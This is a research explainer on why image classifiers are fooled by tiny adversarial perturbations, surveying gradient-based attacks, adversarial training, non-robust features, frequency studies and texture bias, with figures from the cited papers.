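# Why learned models rely on fragile signals: is gradient descent too smart or too dumb?

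## What does it mean to call gradient descent too smart or too dumb?

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "bird" or "bicycle". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An algorithm called gradient descent sets the constants in that arithmetic by fitting the network to a large collection of labelled images. The trained network usually labels new photographs very well. But someone who can inspect the network can make it mislabel a photograph, often with high confidence, by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called such altered images adversarial examples. They made one from every image they tried, in every network they studied.

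Researchers still disagree about why learned models rely on fragile signals. One explanation is that gradient descent is too smart, because it learns every pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Another is that it is too dumb, because it finds a rule that works almost everywhere and misses a cleaner rule that would not break. "Smart" and "dumb" are figures of speech, since the algorithm has no insight, and the dispute needs more exact terms before evidence can help settle it.

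### The gradient that trains a network also breaks it

A network's constants are its weights, written θ. For an image x with correct label y, a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version generally used, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of images at each step.

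An attacker can run the same calculation on the other input, as Zack M. Davis explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on what adversarial examples reveal about machine learning. The attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

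x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount ε, depending on the sign of the gradient. With GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label. That is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

These small steps have a large effect because there are so many of them. A linear classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε · m · n. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and steps of 0.01, the shift is 15. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 0.04, because it mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten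 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Steps of 0.25, on a scale where black to white is 1, raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

### How researchers measure fragility

An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into any other image, so a test of fragility needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker can make, by a stated measure of size. The most common measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A typical ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 of the full brightness range. A budget in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, instead allows large changes to a few pixels.

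Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget, so trying a better attack can only lower the figure. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One of the paper's networks kept 56.1% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, all with a budget of 8.

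The multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small signed step that raises the loss, moving the image back to the nearest permitted point if the step exceeds the budget. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at many different altered images but at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that attackers who use only gradients are unlikely to do much better.

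PGD also supplies a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on natural images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average, over labelled images (x, y), of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted changes δ

In practice, each training step first tackles the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by attacking the current network with PGD. It then tackles the outer minimum, which is the trainer's problem, by updating the weights on the attacked images. This procedure produced the network with 45.8% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

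### A sloppy fit, and why it does not explain enough

Davis begins with the guess most people would make, that the networks overfit. Gradient descent takes the first solution it reaches on its way downhill, and one would expect such a solution to behave oddly on inputs outside the training data. He compares it to a program thrown together to pass a set of tests, with bugs in whatever the tests don't cover.

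Transfer is the main evidence against this guess. An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a second, separately trained model. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a small network on each. Test images altered just enough to fool the first network every time fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the alterations by about 40% raised the figure to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. Transfer is therefore a matter of degree, and *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where it does not occur. Still, accidents private to each network would not produce rates like these, and Davis remarks that separate hasty programs seem unlikely to share a bug.

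A reader objected under his essay that people who solve the same programming puzzle often write the same bug. This is a good objection, because transfer rules out independent accidents, but networks with similar designs and training could still share a systematic failing. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer this way, proposing that these networks all resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data and therefore err in the same directions. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the deep network was instead compared with a network built from strongly nonlinear units, the figure was 54.3%. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that transfer occurs because the data contain predictive but fragile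 patterns, and any two models are likely to find similar ones.

Davis writes that if Ilyas and colleagues are right, gradient descent is "too smart" rather than "too dumb", because the program passed the tests by legitimate means and the people who wrote the tests failed to say what they wanted. For the "too dumb" reading, he points to an experiment with two concentric spheres, in which a network reached almost perfect accuracy without learning the simple rule of comparing distances from the centre. He does not choose between the two readings, and thinks fragile features and high-dimensional geometry together explain most of the phenomenon.

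### Two claims that could be false

On the too-smart account, the fragile pattern lowers error on fresh natural data, so any good learner would use it. Ilyas and colleagues define terms that make this testable. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on natural images, but an attack can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

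A feature can be both highly predictive and fragile. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter than the overall mean in pictures of birds and 0.01 darker in pictures of bicycles, and that independent random variation of about 0.1 hides the difference at any single pixel. No person would see the pattern. But the deviations from the mean add up to about +100 for birds and −100 for bicycles, with a random spread of only 10, so the sign of the sum almost always gives the right answer. An attacker who can darken each pixel of a bird picture by 0.02 turns +100 into −100. The standard loss depends only on whether answers are right and how confident they are, so it does not penalize a model for relying on this sum.

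Two findings would count against the too-smart account. The first is that a model with access to only the fragile patterns does no better than chance on natural images. Ilyas and colleagues report the opposite for a model trained on images in which only adversarial perturbations matched the labels, though *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful such patterns are beyond that setting. The second is that a learner could ignore the fragile patterns without losing accuracy. This is harder to test, and people often overlook it. Even if a fragile pattern predicts the label, a good learner wouldn't need it if something sturdier in the image carried the same information.

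On the too-dumb account, some setting of the network's weights would implement a robust rule at least as accurate as the fragile one, but training fails to find it. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function, including robust ones, but this does not establish that a given network is large enough or that training would find such a function. The account would be false if every robust rule the network can implement were less accurate on natural images. The results of Mądry and colleagues do not settle the question. Their adversarially trained network withstood nearly half of the attacks, but its standard accuracy was about eight points lower. A network of that size may be unable to implement a robust rule without that loss of accuracy, or adversarial training may also have failed to find one.

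The strict versions of the two accounts conflict only over whether a learner must lose accuracy when it gives up the fragile patterns. Otherwise, both can be partly right, because different adversarial examples may have different causes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights and no feature of the data. Such bugs limit how much the too-smart account can explain, but they do not by themselves show that the network could have represented a better rule.

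### Four places where the fault could lie

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that four ingredients determine what a network learns: the training data, the objective (the loss function), the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the architecture (the layout of the network). Their example uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so a network could classify them by shape, number of white pixels or position. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every pixel, learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. A convolutional network could not have learned that rule, because it applies the same small filters all over the image. Position fit the training data and the objective did not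 penalise its use, but it was the fully connected architecture that made the rule available.

The too-smart account places the fault in the data and the objective. The data contain fragile patterns that help prediction, and the standard loss does not distinguish them from sturdy ones. The too-dumb account, taken strictly, has to place the fault in the optimiser or the architecture, because if a robust rule has a standard loss as low as the fragile one, the data and the objective do not determine which one the model learns.

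There is less evidence separating the effects of the optimiser from those of the architecture than the phrase "gradient descent is dumb" suggests. Szegedy and colleagues trained their MNIST networks with L-BFGS instead of SGD, and the networks were still fragile. L-BFGS follows gradients but also estimates the curvature of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the networks' building blocks, which designers had chosen to behave almost linearly because linear parts are easy to train. Their explanation requires an image and its adversarial counterpart to lie in the same linear region of the network, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one.

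Work on shortcuts, the broader class of rules that succeed on familiar data and fail elsewhere, also suggests that architecture affects which features a model relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic data with one feature that was easy to pick up and another that predicted the label better. Linear models showed little bias towards the easy feature, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to create one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Changing the activation function, the small nonlinear step inside each unit, shifted which of the two the network relied on. Neither experiment tested imperceptible perturbations, so they don't show whether adversarial fragility also comes from architecture.

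In the wider debate, "gradient descent" often means all four ingredients together. Davis quotes a 2018 comment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected trouble from "gradient descent, genetic algorithms, or anything like that". Genetic algorithms use no gradients; they mutate candidate solutions and keep the best. Yudkowsky was evidently objecting to the whole practice of searching for a function that fits human-labelled data, and a better optimiser alone would not resolve his objection.

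A successful fix also doesn't always show what caused the problem. Mądry and colleagues changed the training objective and gained robustness. Ilyas and colleagues kept ordinary training but changed the images, and they gained some robustness too. They took this as evidence that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. But they made the new images with the help of an adversarially trained network, so the changed objective had already influenced the data.

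## Are the fragile signals really high-frequency, and are they spurious?

The idea that networks rely on fine, "spurious" detail that people can't see fits some small-image datasets better than it fits large photographs. Adversarial perturbations suggest this idea because they often look like television static when amplified enough to see. It implies that blurring the detail away would make networks robust, and several research groups built defences on it, for example by compressing images as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) describes these defences as unsuccessful. The word "spurious" also covers three different claims, and the too-smart account needs only one of them.

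### Splitting an image into waves

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. For a grey image n pixels wide and n pixels high, the brightness at column p and row q is

x(p, q) = Σ A(i, j) · cos(2π(i·p + j·q)/n + φ(i, j))

The wave (i, j) completes i cycles across the image and j cycles down it, with strength A(i, j) and starting position φ(i, j). The number of cycles is the spatial frequency. Waves with few cycles produce broad areas of light and dark, while waves with many cycles add fine texture and sharpen edges. A crisp outline needs both, so shape does not depend on low frequencies alone.

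*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits an image in two using a chosen radius r. Reversing the transform on only the waves whose distance from zero frequency, √(i² + j²), is at most r gives a low-frequency image. The remaining waves form a high-frequency image, and the two add up to the original. For the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, a radius of 12 keeps about 44% of the waves in the low-frequency image, which looks almost identical to the original in the paper's examples. Natural images have most of their strength at low frequencies, so the high-frequency image is usually faint.

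### The other meaning of "frequency"

Researchers also use "high-frequency" to describe the function that a network computes. A function has a high frequency if its output rises and falls many times as one image changes gradually into another, whatever the images look like. A classifier that adds up pixel values with plus and minus signs alternating in a checkerboard pattern responds only to the finest detail an image can hold. But it is a very smooth function, because its output changes at a constant rate along any straight path between images. Conversely, a classifier that uses only average brightness, and switches its answer each time the average rises by 0.01, relies on the lowest spatial frequency, but its output varies very quickly.

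"Spectral bias", a term associated with a 2019 paper by Rahaman and colleagues, is the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a target function first. It is easy to mistake this for a claim about the frequencies in images. *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) mentions spectral bias alongside work on image frequencies, whereas Wang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that networks tend towards simpler functions.

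Networks do often pick up coarse image content early, but this may be because of the data they are trained on. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. After one pass through the data, it could correctly label about 40% of the training images from the waves within a radius of 4. When they shuffled the labels at random, the network barely learned to use those waves. A fixed preference for coarse content would probably have survived the shuffling. Wang and colleagues conjecture that networks learn coarse content early because people assigned the labels and coarse content predicts those labels best, so using it lowers the loss fastest.

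### Networks can classify from detail that people cannot see

Wang and colleagues show eight test images for which ResNet-18 correctly labelled both the original and the high-frequency part alone. It mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks like the original to a person. Wang and colleagues selected these images, so they show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

In a larger test, networks were trained on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of each image, then tested on unfiltered images. Training on the low-frequency part gave 62% accuracy with a radius of 4 and 77% with a radius of 16. Training on the high-frequency part gave 20% with a radius of 4 and between 9% and 13% with larger radii, where guessing would give 10%. The test was unfair to the high-frequency networks, because the test images contained strong low-frequency waves that these networks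 had never encountered and that could have drowned out the faint detail they had learned to use. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that fine detail is nearly useless.

Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering the training and test images in the same way. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A network that received only high-frequency detail labelled about half of the test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The researchers had to boost the contrast to make this detail visible. With the opposite filter, which left little more than blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

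Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as a complement to their own work, because it shows that networks use features that help prediction but make no sense to people. They also said that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much information each range of frequencies carries. They trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, from scratch on ImageNet photographs reduced to one of eight frequency bands, each 15 units of radius wide. The highest band gave 52.8% accuracy and the others between 56.2% and 59.8%, compared with 73.2% for the full images. The bands evidently carry much of the same information.

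That redundancy raises the question of whether a learner could ignore the fragile patterns without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail by training a network only on frequencies from 0 to 65. It reached 72.1% accuracy, only about one point below the full-image network. But an attack aimed at those same frequencies cut its accuracy to 0.3%, so removing the finest detail had not made the network robust.

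Fine detail can also be meaningful to people. Zhang and colleagues found that networks given only low frequencies assigned spiders from several classes to a single class. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, the networks moved to the correct classes. Some of the restored detail may well be the markings a person would use to tell the spiders apart.

### Why fine detail is easier to overturn

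Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, uses linear features to show why fragility and high frequency often go together. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Let a be the list of weights, and let s(a) be the standard deviation of the sum a·x across the dataset, after shifting the data to have mean zero. The scaled feature is f(x) = a·x / s(a). An attacker who adds a change δ shifts it by a·δ / s(a), whatever the original image was. The feature's average agreement with the label y under the worst permitted attack is therefore

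average of y·f(x) − ε · ‖a‖* / s(a)

The first term is the feature's usefulness on natural images, and the second is the most an attacker can subtract from it. The dual norm ‖a‖* is the most that a change of size 1 can shift the sum. For an ℓ2 budget it is the ordinary length of a, and for an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

If a has length 1, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the feature along a by up to ε / s(a) standard deviations, where s(a) is the standard deviation of natural images in that direction. Suppose that natural images have a standard deviation of 10 along a broad light-and-dark pattern and 0.1 along a fine checkerboard. A perturbation of length 0.5 can then move the broad feature by 0.05 standard deviations and the fine one by 5. Part of the link between fragility and high frequency therefore comes from measuring perturbations by the change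 in pixel values, without accounting for how much natural images vary in each direction.

Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are perpendicular patterns ranked by how much the images vary along them. The high-frequency patterns were less robust and less useful. No single pattern stood out as both useful and fragile, the combination the too-smart account depends on.

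But Goh could construct such features by combining patterns. One way is to add many fragile patterns that each predict the label weakly. Their sum predicts the label well and is easy to reverse. The bird-and-bicycle sum over 10,000 pixels works like this. Another way is to mix a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one. The mixture also meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though only its robust part predicts the label.

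Goh rightly treats the mixture as a flaw in the definition. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework allows such mixtures but say that they cannot explain the experiments. An attack would flip only the useless part of the mixture, so a network trained on the attacked images with new labels would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong class. It would then fail on natural images, whereas their networks generalised to them.

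### Attacks work at other frequencies too

Zhang and colleagues attacked a normally trained ImageNet network with changes restricted to one frequency band at a time. Its accuracy fell from 73.2% to between 3.0% and 17.5%, depending on the band. The lowest frequencies were the hardest to exploit, but even there the attack usually succeeded, so this network's fragility is not confined to fine detail.

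These figures overstate how well the attacks stayed in their bands. PGD rounds every pixel's change to a fixed step up or down, which spreads some of the change into other frequencies. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a version without the rounding. In the examples they tested with it, the network's low-frequency features were fairly stable. But attacks in any band disturbed its high-frequency features, which tended to decide the final label, so even a low-frequency attack could change the label by disturbing them.

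Yin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks by adding waves of equal strength to the images, one at a time. The normally trained network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. When they ran PGD on it, the perturbations were spread across the spectrum, with more high-frequency content than natural images have. They conclude that adversarial examples are "not strictly a high frequency phenomenon". This also explains why JPEG compression fails as a defence, since an attacker can use the frequencies that compression leaves in place.

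*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested low-frequency attacks on leading ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition. The attacks used only the lowest 18.3% of the frequency components given by the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. The defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to these attacks as undefended ones, so their apparent robustness had depended on attackers using high frequencies. But against undefended networks, the restriction gave no advantage over an unrestricted attack, and on CIFAR-10 it made the attack weaker.

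Which frequencies are fragile seems to depend heavily on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that attacks on normally trained networks worked best at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and a smaller version of it. They saw similar patterns with other architectures, image sizes and attack norms. They also removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, which lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 35 on ImageNet. Researchers who worked mainly with CIFAR-10 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that neural networks in general are most vulnerable at high frequencies.

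Two later studies complicate this picture. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the frequencies in a perturbation also depend on the model, and that low-frequency perturbations are effective on CIFAR-10 too. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) compares four networks on three datasets using wavelets, which split an image by both frequency and location. On every dataset, the images changed most in the upper part of the low-frequency range, which fits poorly with a sharp contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the 2024 study measured how much each part of the image changed, whereas Maiya and colleagues measured how much attacks at each frequency lowered accuracy.

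Low-frequency perturbations can fool models without being obvious to people. Maiya and colleagues, who used a budget of 4/255 on the larger datasets, describe theirs as imperceptible. Sharma and colleagues found theirs visible at 16/255, although people could still recognise the pictures.

### Texture is a different question

Texture is the repeated surface pattern of an object, such as elephant skin or honeycomb, and shape is the arrangement of its outline and parts. People can see both, so a network that relies on texture is not necessarily relying on imperceptible detail, although discussions of fragility often confuse texture with such detail.

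In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the fraction of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People mostly choose the shape. ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, gives answers that match the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

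That figure depends heavily on how the test images look. The added texture usually covers the background as well as the object. When *Visual Anagrams* masked the background, the shape scores of ordinary networks rose without retraining. The rise was as large as others had achieved by training networks on restyled images.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the score is only a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new test with separate, clearly recognisable images of shapes and textures. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 means no preference.

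In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, and disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept after each change.

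| | Without texture | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 64% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 76% |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. CLIP is a training method that matches images with captions. By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depended far more on small parts and contours than on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the filter leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial edges, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

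These figures point to training, rather than size, as the reason for the more human-like results of recent models. The two ResNet-50s have 25.6 million parameters each, and the two vision transformers have 86.6 million each. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Both were trained on far more data than an ordinary ImageNet network and with a different objective, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

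A preference for shape and resistance to small perturbations also seem to be largely separate. On the old test, adversarially trained networks appeared much more shape-biased than ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues compared twelve of them with an ordinary network on the new test and found no significant difference in shape bias. If that result holds up, a network can become more robust without relying more on shape, and texture bias is a poor proxy for adversarial fragility.

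### What "spurious" can mean

A *chance correlation* exists only in the training images. Frogs in a small collection might happen to have slightly bluer corners than trucks, and learning this would not help a network classify new pictures. The sloppy-fit explanation is right only if fragile signals are spurious in this sense, and the too-smart account is wrong if they all are. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish using high-frequency detail from overfitting. Their accuracy figures cannot settle whether the signals are spurious, because of the mismatch between training and test images. Yin and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that not all of them are, since their network correctly labelled half of a fresh set of ImageNet photographs, which it could not have done if it had learned only chance correlations.

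An *unstable correlation* holds in one source of images but not in another. Yin and colleagues mention an artificial set of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel gives away the label. A network can score well by relying on that pixel, then fail on images without it. An adversary creates an extreme version of this problem by choosing the change that does the most harm.

Low-frequency changes can also make networks unstable. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks rely more on low frequencies. On CIFAR-10 images with one type of random noise, the adversarially trained network scored 83%, compared with 68% for the ordinary one. On images with simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, it scored 73%, compared with 90% for the ordinary network.

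An *unshared correlation* is a real one that people don't use. It may hold in every natural setting, and people may ignore it only because they can't see it. The too-smart account depends on this meaning of "spurious". Calling such a pattern spurious means judging it by human vision, and sometimes by the standards of a different task. For example, Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied heavily on texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns.

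The too-dumb account requires only that training missed a more robust rule that was equally accurate. The fragile signal doesn't have to be spurious in any of these senses, and for an adversarial bug, it doesn't even have to correlate with the label.

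## What is the evidence that fragile patterns really predict the label?

The best evidence comes from networks that learned to classify photographs from a training set in which almost every label looked wrong. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for some other class, then gave the image that class as its label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled as a ship. A new network trained only on these images still correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have carried some information about the real classes. It is less clear whether that information was fragile, and whether a network needs it to classify accurately.

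### Why ordinary training picks up fragile patterns

In symbols, a feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over natural images x and their labels y, which are +1 or −1. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The minimum sits inside the average because the attacker chooses the worst change for each image separately.

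Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features, b + Σ w_f · f(x), whose sign gives the label. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

−E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))] = −b · E[y] − Σ w_f · E[y · f(x)]

On the right-hand side, each feature appears only through its weight and its usefulness, so if the outline of an ear and an invisible pattern of pixels are equally useful, they lower the loss by the same amount. With cross-entropy, the value of a feature also depends on which others the network already uses. But cross-entropy is still an average over natural images, so it does not reflect what an attacker could do to them. Adversarial training does, because it averages the highest loss an attacker could cause on each image.

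### A thousand weak clues

An example shows how strongly training can push a model towards fragile patterns. It follows *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), on which Ilyas and colleagues loosely based their definitions. Suppose each input is a list of 1,001 numbers. The first number is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the other thousand equals the label times 3/√1000, or about 0.095, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

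Any one of the thousand has a sign that matches the label only about 54% of the time. But together they predict it well, like the faint brightness differences in the bird-and-bicycle example. Their average has a mean of 0.095 times the label and a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

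Suppose an attacker can shift every number by up to 0.19. If the attacker shifts each of the thousand against the label, their average moves from +0.095 to −0.095 times the label, and its accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The first number moves from 1 to 0.81 at worst, which doesn't change its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time. Under the definitions, the average (scaled to variance one) has a usefulness of 0.95, which becomes −0.95 under attack. The first number has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls only to 0.71.

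A learner trained only for accuracy on natural data will rely mostly on the thousand weak clues. The best possible rule combines them with the first number and is right about 99.95% of the time, but the first number changes the answer only in close cases. Under the attack, this rule is right less than 1% of the time. To withstand the attack, a learner has to rely on the first number instead, which lowers its accuracy to 95%.

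The example builds in that loss of accuracy, because the sturdy number is less informative than the fragile ones combined. Real images may not be like this. Ilyas and colleagues themselves give a two-dimensional example in which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A second feature also helps predict the label. They say that training with any standard loss produces a fragile rule that relies on this feature, and that only adversarial training finds the robust rule.

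Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case in which the two classes form bell-shaped clouds centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier labels an input x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Dividing by Σ gives a large weight to directions in which the data vary little, which are the easiest to attack. In this model, adversarial training learns the correct centres but blends Σ with the identity matrix, which represents equal variance in every direction, so the classifier treats the fragile directions as noisier than they are.

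### Filtering the images through a robust network

These examples show that fragile patterns could predict the label. To test whether they do in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets from old ones. They started with a network made robust by adversarial training. Its next-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x), and its last layer computes the label from a weighted sum of those numbers. They treated the numbers as the features the robust network uses.

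For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues picked another training image at random, regardless of class. They adjusted the second image's pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to bring its list of numbers as close as possible to g(x), then gave it the label of x. Because the starting image was random, any feature that the robust network ignored should match the new label only by chance, provided that the adjustment did not change such features. The researchers could not check that assumption directly.

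This produced a "robustified" training set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table shows how networks performed on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training method and images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
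| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images produced a network that withstood about half of the weaker attacks. In the control, the same steps with an ordinary network gave almost no robustness, so the procedure itself did not cause this. Ilyas and colleagues also tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. Results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to make the images, so the robustness did not come simply from reproducing the first network's weights.

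*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ attack. With a budget of 3/255, the network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy and the control network kept 3.4%. But at 8/255, both fell to 2.0%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the robustified set is a counterexample to any claim that a particular optimiser or architecture makes networks fragile regardless of the data. That seems right, but the result helps much less in deciding between the too-smart and too-dumb accounts. If training settles on a poor rule when a better one exists, as the too-dumb account holds, we would also expect it to do better once the images no longer support the poor rule.

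The control set is more revealing. Its images mostly looked like the random images they started from, so their labels seemed wrong to a person. A network trained on them still reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Training on the attacker's labels

A network can respond strongly to a pattern that has nothing to do with the real classes. Suppose it puts a huge weight on some quantity that is close to zero in every natural photograph and carries no information about the label. An attacker can change the network's answer by nudging this quantity, but a second network that learned to rely on the nudges would do no better than chance on real photographs. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish this sensitivity from cases where the attacker reverses a pattern that helps the network classify natural images.

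The experiment with wrong-looking labels tests which of the two applies. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-50. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD towards it, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is enough to change each of the image's 3,072 values by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. They labelled each altered image with its target class, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

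They picked the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, any class could be the target, so the visible content of an image had almost no connection with its label. In the fixed-target set, the target was always the next class in the list, so cats were labeled as deer and deer as dogs. The visible content does predict the training label in this set, but a network that learned what cats look like would call every cat in the test a deer.

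| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

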